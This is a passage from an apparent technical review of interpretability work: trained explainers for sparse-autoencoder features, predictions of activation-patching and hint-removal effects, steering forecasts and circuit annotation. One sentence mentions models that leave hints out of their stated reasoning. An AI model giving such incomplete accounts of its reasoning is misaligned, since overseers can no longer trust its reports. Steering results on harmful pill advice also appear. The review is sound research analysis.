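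Li and colleagues also tested whether the explainer uses the layer number in the question. For each of 100 test questions, they generated ten tokens with the layer number removed and ten with a wrong one. The output matched the original on 77.3% of tokens when the number was removed and 75.2% when it was wrong. The explainer evidently relies almost entirely on the vector. This fits another result, that the nearest-neighbour baseline works better when it searches features from all layers than when it searches only one layer.

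### How a student can beat its teacher

Like some of the adapters that Pepper and colleagues trained, the explainer scores higher than the labels it learned from. To see how, suppose that ten similar directions are all active on city names. Seven have the label "city names", and the other three each have a different, unrelated wrong label. The explainer can't predict from the vectors which three have wrong labels, so it minimizes its loss by giving "city names" a probability of 0.7 and each wrong label 0.1. Its most probable answer is therefore "city names" for all ten directions, which is correct even for the three that were mislabeled.

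This works only if the errors are scattered. If the labelling model had labelled all three "airport codes" because of some quirk detectable from the vectors, the explainer could learn to repeat that mistake. Training on more labels would then make it repeat the mistake more reliably.

The explainer scores 1.8 points higher than the reference labels, 8.7 higher than SelfIE and 11.4 higher than the nearest neighbour. It is safer to conclude from the 1.8-point margin that the explainer's descriptions are on average about as good as the labels, although Li and colleagues say the explainer outperforms them. The explainer is still useful because it needs only the vector.

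### Checking the judge

A judge score means little unless it agrees with human opinion, so Li and colleagues ran a small check. They drew 200 label-prediction pairs and compared them two at a time, making 100 comparisons. In each, a person who had not seen the examples decided which prediction matched its label better, or called it a tie. The judge's ratings gave the same result in 64% of comparisons and the opposite result in 3%. In the remaining 33%, either the person called a tie or the judge rated both pairs equally, but not both.

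The paper's main text reports 81.25% agreement, which includes partial credit. A comparison counted as three-quarters correct if the annotator called a tie and the judge's two ratings differed by only 0.25. The credit is reasonable, since a tie and a small difference are nearly the same opinion. But the check had one annotator, and it tested only whether the judge ranks predictions sensibly, not whether 76.2 is the right overall level. Li and colleagues chose comparisons because a person and a judge may use the scale differently.

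They also looked by hand at 100 descriptions to which the judge had given a zero, and sorted them by what had gone wrong.

| Cause of the zero | Share |
|---|---|
| Reference label wrong, noisy or ambiguous | 43.5% |
| Plain error by the explainer | about 27% |
| Feature active too rarely to characterise | 18% |
| Judge mistaken about a good match | 11% |

Neuronpedia's label for the "rather than" feature is one of the wrong labels. The explainer correctly described the feature as "phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts in ideas or concepts", but the judge gave it zero because the description did not match the label.

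Li and colleagues conclude that the automatic scores may underestimate the explainer. In these 100 cases they do, but by less than the 27% suggests. Li and colleagues also class the rarely active features (active less than 0.001% of the time) as explainer errors, though excusable ones, and including them raises the explainer's share of the errors from 27% to about 45%. They did not check how many high-scoring descriptions reproduced a wrong label, which would also earn full marks. Since bad labels were common among the descriptions that scored zero, there are probably some among those that scored one. The judge score therefore measures how well the explainer predicts Neuronpedia's labels, and it can be too low or too high as a measure of how well the explainer describes the features.

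### How bad the labels can be

Labels of this kind are unreliable in some dictionaries. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which also trains a model to explain autoencoder features, reports a manual check of 200 random features from layer 31 of Google's Gemma-3-27B. For 155 of them, the texts with the highest activity had no discernible common theme. The Neuronpedia label was accurate for 23 of the other 45, so only 11.5% of the sample had both a coherent pattern and a correct label. The check used a different model and a dictionary of 262,000 features, so the share for Llama Scope may be much higher. The missing themes are a bigger problem than the inaccurate labels, because no explainer, however it is trained, can write a good short description of a feature that has no theme.

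*SAEVerbalizer* filters the labels before using them for training or testing. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reduces the dependence on labels by training its explainer in two stages. The explainer first learns from ordinary labels. It then writes several candidate descriptions for a feature, which are ranked by a score computed from the feature's activity in the target model. The explainer trains on pairs of better and worse candidates with direct preference optimisation, which makes the better of two answers more likely relative to the worse one. Wrong labels can still introduce errors in the first stage, but the second stage can correct them using the target model's activity.

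A label can also be accurate but too general to distinguish one feature from another. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) points out that even a feature with a single clean meaning can share its description with many others. For example, "city names" might fairly describe both a feature active on capitals and one active on ports. The simulator scores each feature separately, so it doesn't test whether a description distinguishes a feature from its neighbours.

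### What activates a feature and what it does

All the scores so far concern the texts that activate a feature, which is enough for some purposes. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses labelled features to find the linguistic cues that reveal machine-written text, a task that depends only on which cues a feature responds to. Explaining why a model gave an answer, or changing its behaviour, also requires knowing what the feature does to the output.

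The concept in the texts that activate a feature can differ from the concept the feature promotes in the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. Amplifying it shifts the model's output toward the concept of war. Together, these observations suggest a feature for phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". A label written from the activating texts alone would mention business, which would mislead a developer who amplified the feature to get more business talk.

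Huang and colleagues had raised this problem in 2023 for the neuron explanations that GPT-4 wrote for GPT-2 XL. They first tested how well the explanations described the inputs that activate each neuron. They sampled 300 neurons from the roughly 1,700 whose explanations had a simulator score of at least 0.8, the top 0.6% of all neurons. For each explanation, they had another model produce words and phrases that fit it, put these into sentences, and checked whether the neuron responded. The neurons responded to 64% of the strings that fit their explanations, and the explanations covered only half of the strings that activated the neurons. Explanations with higher simulator scores did no better on this test (correlation −0.1).

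In their second test, Huang and colleagues checked the explanations causally, using tasks that involved numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron encodes the year, giving it the value it has on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers replaced the values of a growing share of neurons, starting with those whose explanations most clearly mentioned the concept. Except on the number tasks, this changed the output about as often as replacing randomly chosen neurons.

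Single neurons may be too small a unit, and Huang and colleagues never found a task in which replacing one neuron changed the answer. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the interventions worked far better when the researchers ranked neurons by how closely their activity followed the concept's words. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons in this ranking accounted for 80% of the effect. The neurons that respond to a concept did affect the output, but GPT-4's explanations were poor at identifying them.

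### Descriptions from the output side

Sparse autoencoder features were supposed to be a better unit of analysis than neurons, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues asked the same question about features from Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-2 small. They compared the usual labels with two methods that describe a feature by its effect and take little compute.

The first, VocabProj, treats the feature's direction as if it were the model's final activation and reads off which tokens it would favour:

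*w* = *W*ᵤ LayerNorm(*v*)

*W*ᵤ is the matrix that turns the last activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and LayerNorm is the rescaling the model applies just before it. Computing the scores takes a single matrix multiplication and no input text. A language model then summarises the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. The second method, TokenChange, sets the feature to a high value while the model processes 32 random prompts, and lists the tokens whose scores change most.

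One experiment tested descriptions against the model's output by amplifying the described feature while the model continued open-ended prompts such as "I think". The same was done with two random features, and a judge model had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the description. Guessing would be right a third of the time. For Gemma features from the residual stream, the judge picked the right set 49.2% of the time with the usual labels, and 56.5% and 54.9% of the time with descriptions from the two output-based methods.

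Across the models, the usual labels were better at predicting what activates a feature, and the output-based descriptions were better at predicting what it does, often by a large margin. Combining the two kinds of evidence generally worked best on both tests. The usual labels came from Neuronpedia, and the Llama features came from a smaller dictionary in the Llama Scope collection, so the data in this test are close to what Li and colleagues used for training.

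Gur-Arieh and colleagues read the input and output descriptions of 100 Gemma features, counting only descriptions that had passed their tests. The two descriptions were similar in 41% of cases. In 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input description, and in another 23% the two described different aspects that made sense together, as with the trade-war feature. In the remaining 13%, they had no clear relation.

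Output-based descriptions are limited to what the vocabulary can express, so a feature that tracks position in a sentence, for example, is hard to describe this way. The researchers acknowledge that the output test is noisy, and they did not separate concepts that a feature promotes from those it suppresses. The descriptions did help with features that are never active on the available text, which the usual method can't label. Prompts built from output-based descriptions activated 62% of such features in the residual stream but only 9% of those in the MLP layers. Most of the successful prompts consisted of a start marker and one other token, which shows that these features can be active but gives little evidence of their role in ordinary text.

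### Using labels to steer a model

The difference matters for steering, which means amplifying a feature to push the model's output in a chosen direction. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) describes a feature that is active on the word "primary" and has a high input score (0.82). When amplified strongly, it makes the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". The label would be correct about the input, but the feature is nearly useless for making a model write about primary things. Features with a high output score and a low input score gave more fluent and relevant text. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds, across several methods and tasks, that choosing features only by how strongly their activity correlates with a behaviour gives suboptimal steering.

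Some features are hard to describe by the texts that activate them. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports one that makes the model produce words associated with reputation. The texts on which it is active share no simple theme, except that a word about reputation is likely to come next. A labelling model given only these texts has to find a complicated pattern in them, even though the feature's effect on the output is simple.

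Even when a feature has a clean input label and a real effect, the label is a poor guide to the size of that effect. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) studied GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Some features responded strongly to one particular name. Switching off such a feature lowered the model's preference for the right name by 0.7, compared with an average preference of 3.73. Yet with fifteen of these features off at once, the model still chose correctly on 98% of prompts. Features that responded more selectively to their name tended to have smaller causal effects (a correlation of −0.56). This is one independent researcher's preprint about one task in a small, old model, so the negative correlation may not hold elsewhere. The weaker claim that a feature can be highly selective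 and still dispensable is consistent with the other studies.

A model can also describe a feature's effect on itself. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026), researchers give a model that handles both images and text a blank picture, add a feature's direction to the activations in the part that processes images, and ask the model to describe what it sees. This takes one run and no example images. They also combine this method with evidence from the images that most activate the feature, much as Gur-Arieh and colleagues combine input and output evidence for text.

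An explainer can be trained with the same loss on input-based labels, output-based descriptions, or both, and VocabProj would produce the output-based descriptions with little compute. Li and colleagues trained their explainer on Neuronpedia's labels, which are input-based, so its answer "city names" predicts which texts will activate the direction. To predict how changing an activation affects the output, the explainer needs training answers from experiments that make such changes.

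## Predicting what happens when an activation is replaced

Li and colleagues used activation patching to replace activations in a target model as it processed many short factual prompts. They recorded the model's answer each time and trained an explainer to predict it. The explainer receives the original prompt and the replacement activation, but not the text that the replacement came from.

### From two sentences to a training example

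The prompts come from CounterFact, a public collection of facts, each with a subject ("Paris"), a relation ("is the capital of") and an object ("France"). The target model receives the subject and relation and must supply the object. For each prompt *x*, Li and colleagues pick a second prompt *x′* with the same relation but a different subject and object, such as "Rome is the capital of". A model could continue both sentences with "the", which would hide any difference between them. Both prompts therefore include an instruction to respond with one of several listed answers (here France, Spain, UK, Italy, Egypt or "unknown") and nothing else.

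Li and colleagues patch a block *B* of neighbouring layers at once instead of a single layer. They average the activations from the run on *x′* at one token position *t* over the block:

*v* = (1/|*B*|) Σ *h*(ℓ, t)(*x′*), summed over the layers ℓ in *B*

They then put this one vector into every layer of the block in the run on *x*:

M(*x*; *h*(ℓ, t)(*x*) ← *v* for every ℓ in *B*)

Finally, they compare the most likely next token with the original answer, "France".

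If the patch at "Paris" changes the answer to "Italy", the explainer learns to write "the most likely output would change to Italy". If the answer stays the same, it learns to write "the output would remain unchanged from France". The question contains *x*, *v*, the patched token and the layer numbers. When the patch is at "Paris", only *v* depends on whether the second sentence was about Rome or Madrid.

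Li and colleagues divide Llama-3.1-8B into four blocks of eight layers and Qwen3-8B, the other target, into four blocks of nine. They patch whole blocks to get enough cases in which the output changes, because a patch in a single layer often comes after other positions have already picked up information about Paris from earlier layers. Averaging the activations across a block keeps the question short, since the explainer needs one vector instead of eight or nine. But the average is not an activation the target produced at any one layer, so the explainer learns about a cruder operation than ordinary one-layer patching.

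Li and colleagues also filtered the examples so that the patch changes the output in about half of them. In the raw data, most patches leave the output unchanged, while patches at certain combinations of token and layer always change it. An explainer could therefore do very well by learning those combinations and answering "unchanged" everywhere else. For Llama, filtering left 13,454 training examples and 5,600 test examples, of which 6,941 and 2,843 respectively are changes.

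The balance holds overall but not at each location. The following shares come from their counts for the Llama test set.

| Patched token | Layers 0–7 | Layers 8–15 | Layers 16–23 | Layers 24–31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the subject ("Paris") | 94% changed | 80% | 72% | 27% |
| Relation ("is the capital of") | 57% | 14% | 6% | 6% |
| Original answer in the list ("France") | 67% | 95% | 54% | 7% |
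| Second prompt's answer in the list ("Italy") | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Any other listed answer | 26% | 23% | 33% | 8% |

The filtering makes these rates different from those that random patching would give, but they show that an explainer can learn a lot about the outcome from the patch's location alone.

The questions are also worded misleadingly. They ask what would happen if someone "added" a feature to a token or "steered" a layer towards it, but the procedure replaces the activation *h* with *v*. Adding *v* would give *h* + *v*, which still contains the information about Paris. The wording does not affect the explainer's test scores, because the explainer learns what the questions mean from the recorded answers. But a developer who takes the wording literally and uses the explainer to plan a steering experiment would get a prediction about a different operation.

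### What the explainers get right

Li and colleagues use three scores. Suppose the correct answer is that the output changes to "Italy".

- **Has-changed F1** measures only whether the explainer is right that the output changes. "Changes to Spain" would count as correct. The score is the average of two F1 values, one for changed and one for unchanged cases. On balanced data, guessing at random scores about 50, and always giving the same verdict scores about 33.
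- **Content match** measures only whether the explainer names the right output. "Remains unchanged from Italy" would count as correct.
- **Exact match** requires both parts to be right.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to explain themselves and each other. They also trained versions of the self-explainers on questions with one part left out. All scores are out of 100.

| Explainer | Qwen as target: exact match | Has-changed F1 | Content match | Llama as target: exact match | Has-changed F1 | Content match |
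|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the target | 64.0 | 80.2 | 71.0 | 48.6 | 77.5 | 54.6 |
| Copy, without the activation | 59.9 | 76.5 | 68.6 | 45.2 | 73.9 | 50.8 |
| Copy, without the layer numbers | 65.0 | 80.0 | 72.7 | 49.7 | 76.9 | 55.7 |
| Copy, without the patched token | 63.9 | 79.4 | 71.7 | 47.3 | 76.1 | 53.4 |
| The other model | 54.1 | 73.9 | 65.4 | 41.7 | 75.1 | 47.6 |
| Untrained target | 5.0 | 24.4 | 18.8 | 3.2 | 31.4 | 7.0 |

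The explainers predict much better after training. Li and colleagues say the untrained models generally guess at random whether the output changes, but those models' has-changed scores are well below 50, closer to what a model would get by nearly always giving the same answer. The untrained models may do poorly partly because the question asks about "inserting" a feature without explaining the operation. Even after training, the explainers are far from accurate enough to replace patching. Qwen's full answer about itself is wrong in 36% of cases, and Llama's in 51%.

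### How much comes from the activation

Without the activation, exact match falls by 4.1 points for the copy of Qwen and by 3.4 points for the copy of Llama. These drops are well outside the standard errors of 0.4 and 0.7 points, so the activation does help. But both copies still reach about 93% of their full score without it, so they can evidently infer most of their correct answers from the prompt and the location of the patch.

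An explainer can often predict the outcome without seeing *v*, which makes this result less strange. In about half of the cases the output doesn't change, so the correct content is the target's normal answer, which a copy of the target can work out from the prompt. In some of the other cases the patched token is itself the second prompt's answer. If someone patches "Italy" in the list of options, for example, "changes to Italy" is a good guess. The vector should matter most when the patch is at "Paris" and the explainer has to choose between Italy, Spain and Egypt. Li and colleagues do not report scores for these cases separately.

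The counts for Llama also show how well a simple lookup table would predict whether the output changes. The table would use only the block of layers and whether the patched token belongs to the subject, the relation, the original answer or another listed answer. For each combination, it would give whichever verdict was more common in the training data. Its has-changed F1 on the test set would be about 74. The trained copy of Llama, which has 8 billion parameters, scores 73.9 without the activation and 77.5 with it, so it beats the table only when it is given the activation.

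The lookup table can't identify which option is the second prompt's answer, because that answer depends on *x′*. If it could, its score would rise to about 82, higher than any explainer's score for Llama. In principle an explainer could infer the second prompt's answer from *v*, but the score of 77.5 suggests that it often doesn't.

Leaving the layer numbers or the patched token out of the question barely changes the exact match, which is even slightly higher without the layer numbers. Li and colleagues think this is because the explainer can recover the location from the rest of the question. To check, they trained Llama to name the patched token and the layers from only the text and the vector, and it got both right 98.7% of the time. The vector therefore contains plenty of information about its origin that a model can learn to read. But this information is redundant when the question already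 states the location, so high accuracy at naming the location doesn't mean that the explainer understands the effect of the patch.

The results without the activation vector also complicate the comparison between models. When Qwen is the target, a copy of Qwen that never sees the vector scores higher (59.9) than Llama with the vector (54.1). When Llama is the target, a copy of Llama without the vector scores 45.2, and Qwen with it scores 41.7. The copy most likely has an advantage because it starts out giving the same answers to the prompts as the target, which another model may not. The one exception is has-changed F1 for Llama, where Qwen with the vector (75.1) is slightly ahead of the copy without it (73.9).

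Li and colleagues take the copies' lead as support for privileged access, the idea that a model has an advantage in explaining itself. In this task, a good part of the lead doesn't require reading the activation. They did not train the other model without the vector, so the size of that part is unclear. If Llama scored about 54 on Qwen with or without the vector, it would be gaining nothing from the vector, and its deficit would reflect two different weaknesses.

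### Single interventions and circuits

The explainer learns to predict the outcome of one intervention at a time on a short factual prompt, which is narrower than Li and colleagues' description of the task as explaining the causal structure of a model's activations. A correct prediction for a patch at "Paris" doesn't show which attention heads move the information about the city to the end of the prompt, or what the later layers do with it.

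A description of those steps would be a circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) represents a model as a graph whose nodes are components, such as attention heads, and whose edges are direct causal pathways between them. A circuit is a part of this graph, and it faithfully explains a task if the model behaves the same way on the task after researchers ablate everything outside the circuit. Even perfect patching predictions for the Paris prompt would not meet this standard, because they would contain no edges and would not show that any group of components is sufficient for the task.

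The same paper points out that the usual methods for finding circuits average their scores over a whole dataset and return one circuit, which assumes that the model uses the same computation for every example. A single patching result avoids this problem because it concerns only one pair of prompts.

What a patch tests depends heavily on the pair of prompts. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), which uses patching to study multiple-choice questions, notes that the counterfactual prompt essentially defines the task. In its experiments, that prompt changes either the symbol that marks the correct answer or the answer's content, and the two kinds of patch test different things. Li and colleagues' pairs always change the subject and keep the relation, so their explainer's scores don't show whether it could predict the result of a patch from a prompt that keeps the subject and changes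 the relation, such as "Paris lies on the river".

### Describing circuits with language models

Two systems from 2026 use language models to describe circuits, but neither trains a model on circuits and their descriptions. Both start from an attribution graph, which shows the neurons or features that contributed to one output and estimates how strongly they influenced each other. To make sense of such a graph, researchers usually sort its nodes into named groups, such as "Texas" or "say a capital". This can take one to two hours per graph, according to *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026).

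They prompt GPT-5 mini to describe and group the features. It first describes each feature from five texts that activate it and from the output tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigns the rest in batches, and merges or drops groups in a final pass. Patel and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-2B with 100 questions such as the capital of the state containing Dallas, where the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. In 97 cases the annotation contained a group for the intermediate state or country. In two of the other three, the relevant features were in the graph but GPT-5 mini missed them. Switching off the groups it found lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling their activity raised it, so the groups take part in the computation.

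A graph of 40 to 80 features costs about five cents to annotate, and one of about 585 features costs about 60 cents. The grouping is inexpensive partly because it leaves out much of the graph. GPT-5 mini names the parts of a circuit, but Patel and colleagues concede that it doesn't receive the features' layers or positions, or their influence on one another. On arithmetic, where earlier work had already found the internal structure, the resulting labels were too coarse to capture it.

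The other system uses more of the causal information. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, compute two measurements for every neuron in a graph:

input attribution of token *i* = *x*ᵢ · ∂*m*/∂*x*ᵢ

output contribution to token *j* = *m* · ∂*y*ⱼ/∂*m*

Here *m* is the neuron's activity, *x*ᵢ is the embedding of an input token and *y*ⱼ is the model's score for a possible next token. The first quantity estimates how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activity, and the second estimates how much the neuron raised or lowered the score of each possible next token. An algorithm groups neurons with similar measurements. Language models then write separate descriptions of each group's inputs and outputs, and a simulator scores the descriptions by how well they predict the measurements. The input descriptions come from an existing explainer fine-tuned to describe single neurons,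 and the output descriptions come from prompting Claude Haiku 4.5.

On eight groups from a hand-analysed circuit for the Dallas question, the automatic input descriptions scored about the same as a human expert's (0.774 for the automatic descriptions and 0.779 for the expert's), and the automatic output descriptions scored higher than the expert's (0.812 and 0.648). The comparison gives the language models an advantage, because Arora and colleagues kept the best of 20 automatic descriptions for each group.

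They then tested the groups by intervening on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which normally answers "Austin" with a probability of 96.5%. Switching off the group "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer at 93.4%. Switching off "Dallas Texas" lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. In both cases, the label would have helped someone predict the result.

The labels were less helpful in a second experiment, which used a prompt about pills. Without intervention, the model gave harmful advice in 28% of responses. Switching off the group "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88%, as the name suggests it would. But switching off "medication safety deflection" lowered it to 0%, and switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" raised it to 56%, both the opposite of what the labels suggest. Even a description based on causal measurements can therefore be misleading about what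 an intervention will do, which is a reason to train on the outcomes of interventions directly, as Li and colleagues do.

### Forecasting the effects of steering

Researchers can also predict the outcome of an intervention without generating any text. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measures how well a concept inside the model lines up with the model's output vocabulary. Across 24 families of concepts in each of five models, the peak value of this measure correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest change in probability that steering could produce. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) aims to predict from a model's hidden states whether a steering attempt will succeed before the model generates the full response.

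Steering towards one behaviour often changes others. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured these side effects among 67 behaviours in three open-weight models. They found that the size of a side effect depends mainly on the behaviour being steered towards. They could also predict its direction from the model's activations before any steering, substantially more accurately than simple baselines did.

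These results provide a baseline for trained explainers. A numerical forecast can't answer a free-form question, but it may need much less training and no generated text. Li and colleagues compare their explainers only with each other and with untrained models. Comparing them with a small classifier trained on the same prompts, locations and vectors would show how much of the patching task needs a language model.

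In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera (2025) fine-tuned seven language models to detect when someone has added a vector to their residual stream and to name the concept it represents. The best model detected 95.5% of the injections for concepts outside its training set and named 71.2% of the concepts, with no false alarms on unmodified inputs. Although the trained models could detect injections, they were easier to steer than the originals. The training changes the model being explained, a situation that *Introspective Coupling* (2026) examines more closely. The task is also easier to define than predicting an effect, because the correct answer for a "London" vector is "London", whatever the vector does to the model's next word.

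## Saying which parts of the input changed the answer

Li and colleagues also trained explainers to predict the results of input ablation, which compares the target model's output with and without part of the text. In these experiments, the removed part is always a hint that follows a multiple-choice question. The explainers predict whether removing the hint changes the target's most likely answer, and what the answer is without the hint.

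### From a hint to a training example

The questions come from MMLU, a large public collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Take the question about the first US president, with Washington as A and Adams as B:

1. The researchers pick one of the four letters at random, say B, and append the hint "The answer is B".
2. They run Qwen3-8B on the question with the hint and tell it to output only a letter. It answers B.
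3. They run it again without the hint, and it answers A.
4. The explainer receives the question and the hint, followed by "If the hint were removed how would the assistant answer change?"
5. It learns to write that the most likely output would change to "Answer: A". If Qwen had answered A both times, it would learn to write that the output would remain unchanged from "Answer: A".

The letter in the training sentence is always the target's answer to the question without the hint, whether or not the hint changed that answer. The explainer never receives the target's answer to the question with the hint.

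The other target, the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, received a different hint: "The answer to the previous, unrelated question was B." Li and colleagues chose the wordings so that each target would produce enough changed and unchanged answers, but the rates still differ. Removing the hint changes the answer in 67% of Qwen's 1,395 test questions and 37% of Llama's. Llama's answers evidently depend quite often on a hint that is explicitly about another question. Because the wordings differ, scores for explaining Qwen and Llama are not comparable.

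### How well the explainers predict the change

The researchers trained each model to explain itself and the other. The measures are the same as for patching, and content match here means that the explainer got the answer letter right. The last column is exact match divided by content match, which is the share of those cases where the verdict was also correct.

| Target | Explainer | Exact match | Has-changed F1 | Content match | Verdict right, given the right letter |
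|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 83.4 | 87.0 | 90.6 | 92% |
| Qwen | Llama | 58.1 | 70.5 | 71.6 | 81% |
| Llama | Llama | 63.8 | 74.2 | 75.3 | 85% |
| Llama | Qwen | 56.7 | 71.3 | 67.8 | 84% |

Each model explains itself better than the other model explains it, by 25 points for Qwen and 7 for Llama. Most of Llama's lead comes from better predicting which letter Llama gives without a hint. Once they get that letter right, the two explainers are almost equally accurate on the verdict for Llama.

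Untrained Qwen has an exact match of 8.9 and predicts that the answer would change in only 8.6% of cases. It names the right letter for 96.4% of the unchanged answers and 10.3% of the changed ones. Li and colleagues conclude that explicit training is essential, and compare the result with models that leave hints out of their reasoning. But the prompt they print for the untrained model gives the question and the hint, then asks whether the output "would change" without mentioning that the hint will be removed, so the model has to guess what the change is. The figures are also inconsistent. A third of the test answers are unchanged, so a model that gets nearly all of those letters right and almost always predicts "unchanged" should have an exact match above 20. Training does improve the results, but this baseline probably exaggerates the improvement.

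### Working out the answer without the hint

The question includes no vectors from inside the target, so the explainer can use only the text and what it has learned about the target. A copy of Qwen could work out its own answer without the hint and compare it with the hinted letter. If the two match, removing the hint should not change Qwen's answer. If they differ, the copy has to predict whether Qwen would have followed the hint.

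For Qwen that judgement is easy. A random letter contradicts the plain answer in about 75% of questions, and the answer changes in 67%, so Qwen follows roughly nine out of ten contradicting hints (assuming hints only pull the answer towards the hinted letter). An explainer with Qwen's correct plain answer could therefore be right about 92% of the time by saying "changed" whenever the hint contradicts it. The trained copy's verdicts are also right 92% of the time when its letter is right. This rule is enough to explain its score, though the copy may have learned something else that works equally well.

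The rule would do badly for Llama, which follows only about half of the contradicting hints. It would give the right verdict on about 62% of questions, compared with 85% for the trained copy of Llama when it gets the letter right. The copy has probably learned something about when Llama follows hints, for example that a hint affects the answer more on questions Llama finds difficult. This knowledge is useful, but an outsider could learn it too.

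### What the removal of one span misses

Every question in the training set is about the hint, so the explainer never has to find the part of the text that may have changed the answer. A user who wonders why a model gave a strange answer to a long email usually doesn't know which part to ask about.

The explainer also does not rank the words in the text. Suppose one hint lowers the probability of answer A from 95% to 55%, and another leaves it at 95%. A is the most likely answer in both cases, so the training sentence is the same, although the first hint had a large effect. Ranking the parts of a text would require deleting each part separately and measuring a numerical difference, such as the change in probability.

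Two cues that point to the same answer can hide each other's influence from input ablation, and a trained explainer inherits this problem. Suppose the question about the first president comes with a teacher's note and an answer key, both of which wrongly point to Adams:

| Text given to the model | Answer |
|---|---|
| Question, note and key | B (Adams) |
| Question and key | B (Adams) |
| Question and note | B (Adams) |
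| Question alone | A (Washington) |

An explainer that had learned the task perfectly would output "unchanged" for deleting the note alone and for deleting the key alone. Both outputs would be correct, although deleting both cues changes the answer. Li and colleagues put one hint in each question, so their results don't show whether an explainer could predict the effect of deleting two cues at once.

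### Reporting how much each factor counts

A model can also learn to state the weights of several factors at once. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, first gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini new preferences, so that the right answer would be known. They invented 100 characters, each of whom makes one type of choice. "Macbeth", for instance, chooses between condos that differ in five attributes such as size and ceiling height. Each attribute *i* has a random weight ω*ᵢ* between −100 and 100, and the character picks the option with the higher total:

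score = ω₁*o*₁ + ω₂*o*₂ + … + ω₅*o*₅

where *oᵢ* is the option's normalised value on that attribute. With a weight of 60 for size and −40 for ceiling height, a condo with values of 1 on both scores 20, and one with 0.5 and 0 scores 30, so (leaving out the other three attributes) Macbeth takes the smaller condo with the low ceiling.

The training data contained 50 choices per character but not the weights. Plunkett and colleagues then had the trained models make new choices and used logistic regression to estimate the weights they were using. These estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine a choice and report only how heavily they weighed each attribute.

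| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, without the new preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After training on reports as well | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The numbers are correlations between the weights the models reported and the weights they used. For the last row, the researchers trained the models to report the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The original models' near-zero correlations rule out common-sense guessing as an explanation for accurate reports. The models also couldn't infer the weights from their earlier choices, because reports and choices took place in separate conversations. Plunkett and colleagues also report that the training helped at least somewhat with preferences the models already had. They take no position on whether the models introspect.

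This provides the ranking that the hint task lacks, though only for factors that someone has already listed. But the weights describe a general policy for choosing condos, which the model learned from choices that follow a simple sum. In the example with the note and the key, no sum of separate effects would be correct, because each cue's effect depends on whether the other is present.

### Finding causes in ordinary conversations

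*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a pipeline for studying causes that nobody planted. It samples 30 responses from a target model to each of thousands of prompts, mostly from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses, flags unexpected behaviour, and then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find the cause. After each edit, another model counts how often the behaviour still occurs in fresh responses. A judge model then checks whether the experiments support the explanation.

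In one case, Gemma-3-27B described a 50-line script containing a function `randomNum(max, min)` and wrongly said that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 9, when the highest value is 11. It made this kind of error in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, so the names had misled it. In another case, Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and always included *Phineas and Ferb*. Its reasoning mentioned the show's popularity, but when the researchers moved the show from the top of the list to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

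The `randomNum` error also has a joint cause, but unlike with the note and the key, changing either part alone removes most of the effect. Renaming only `max` reduced the error rate from about 87% to 17%, and renaming only `min` reduced it to 7%. These reductions add up to 150 percentage points, more than the original error rate. For the note and the key, the separate effects add up to zero. The effect of a single edit therefore doesn't measure that part's share of the responsibility.

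Karvonen and colleagues turn the experiments into claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". They count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The false claims are plausible because they come from hypotheses that the investigating model chose to test. An investigation costs one or two dollars, and the 28,330 investigations for the smaller target's training data cost about $26,000.

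They first used the claims to test whether tools that read activations help to identify causes. Claude Opus 4.8 estimated the probability that each claim about Gemma was true, either from the conversation alone or with a tool. The score is AUROC, the chance that a random true claim gets a higher probability than a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. Opus scored 0.814 without tools and 0.812 with sparse autoencoder features. It scored 0.810 with activation oracles and 0.808 with natural-language autoencoders, two kinds of model that describe activations in words. These descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder's output stated the causal link for only three of 479 true claims. Knowing what the activations represent was evidently not enough to tell which part of the prompt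 mattered.

### Training models to predict the effect of an edit

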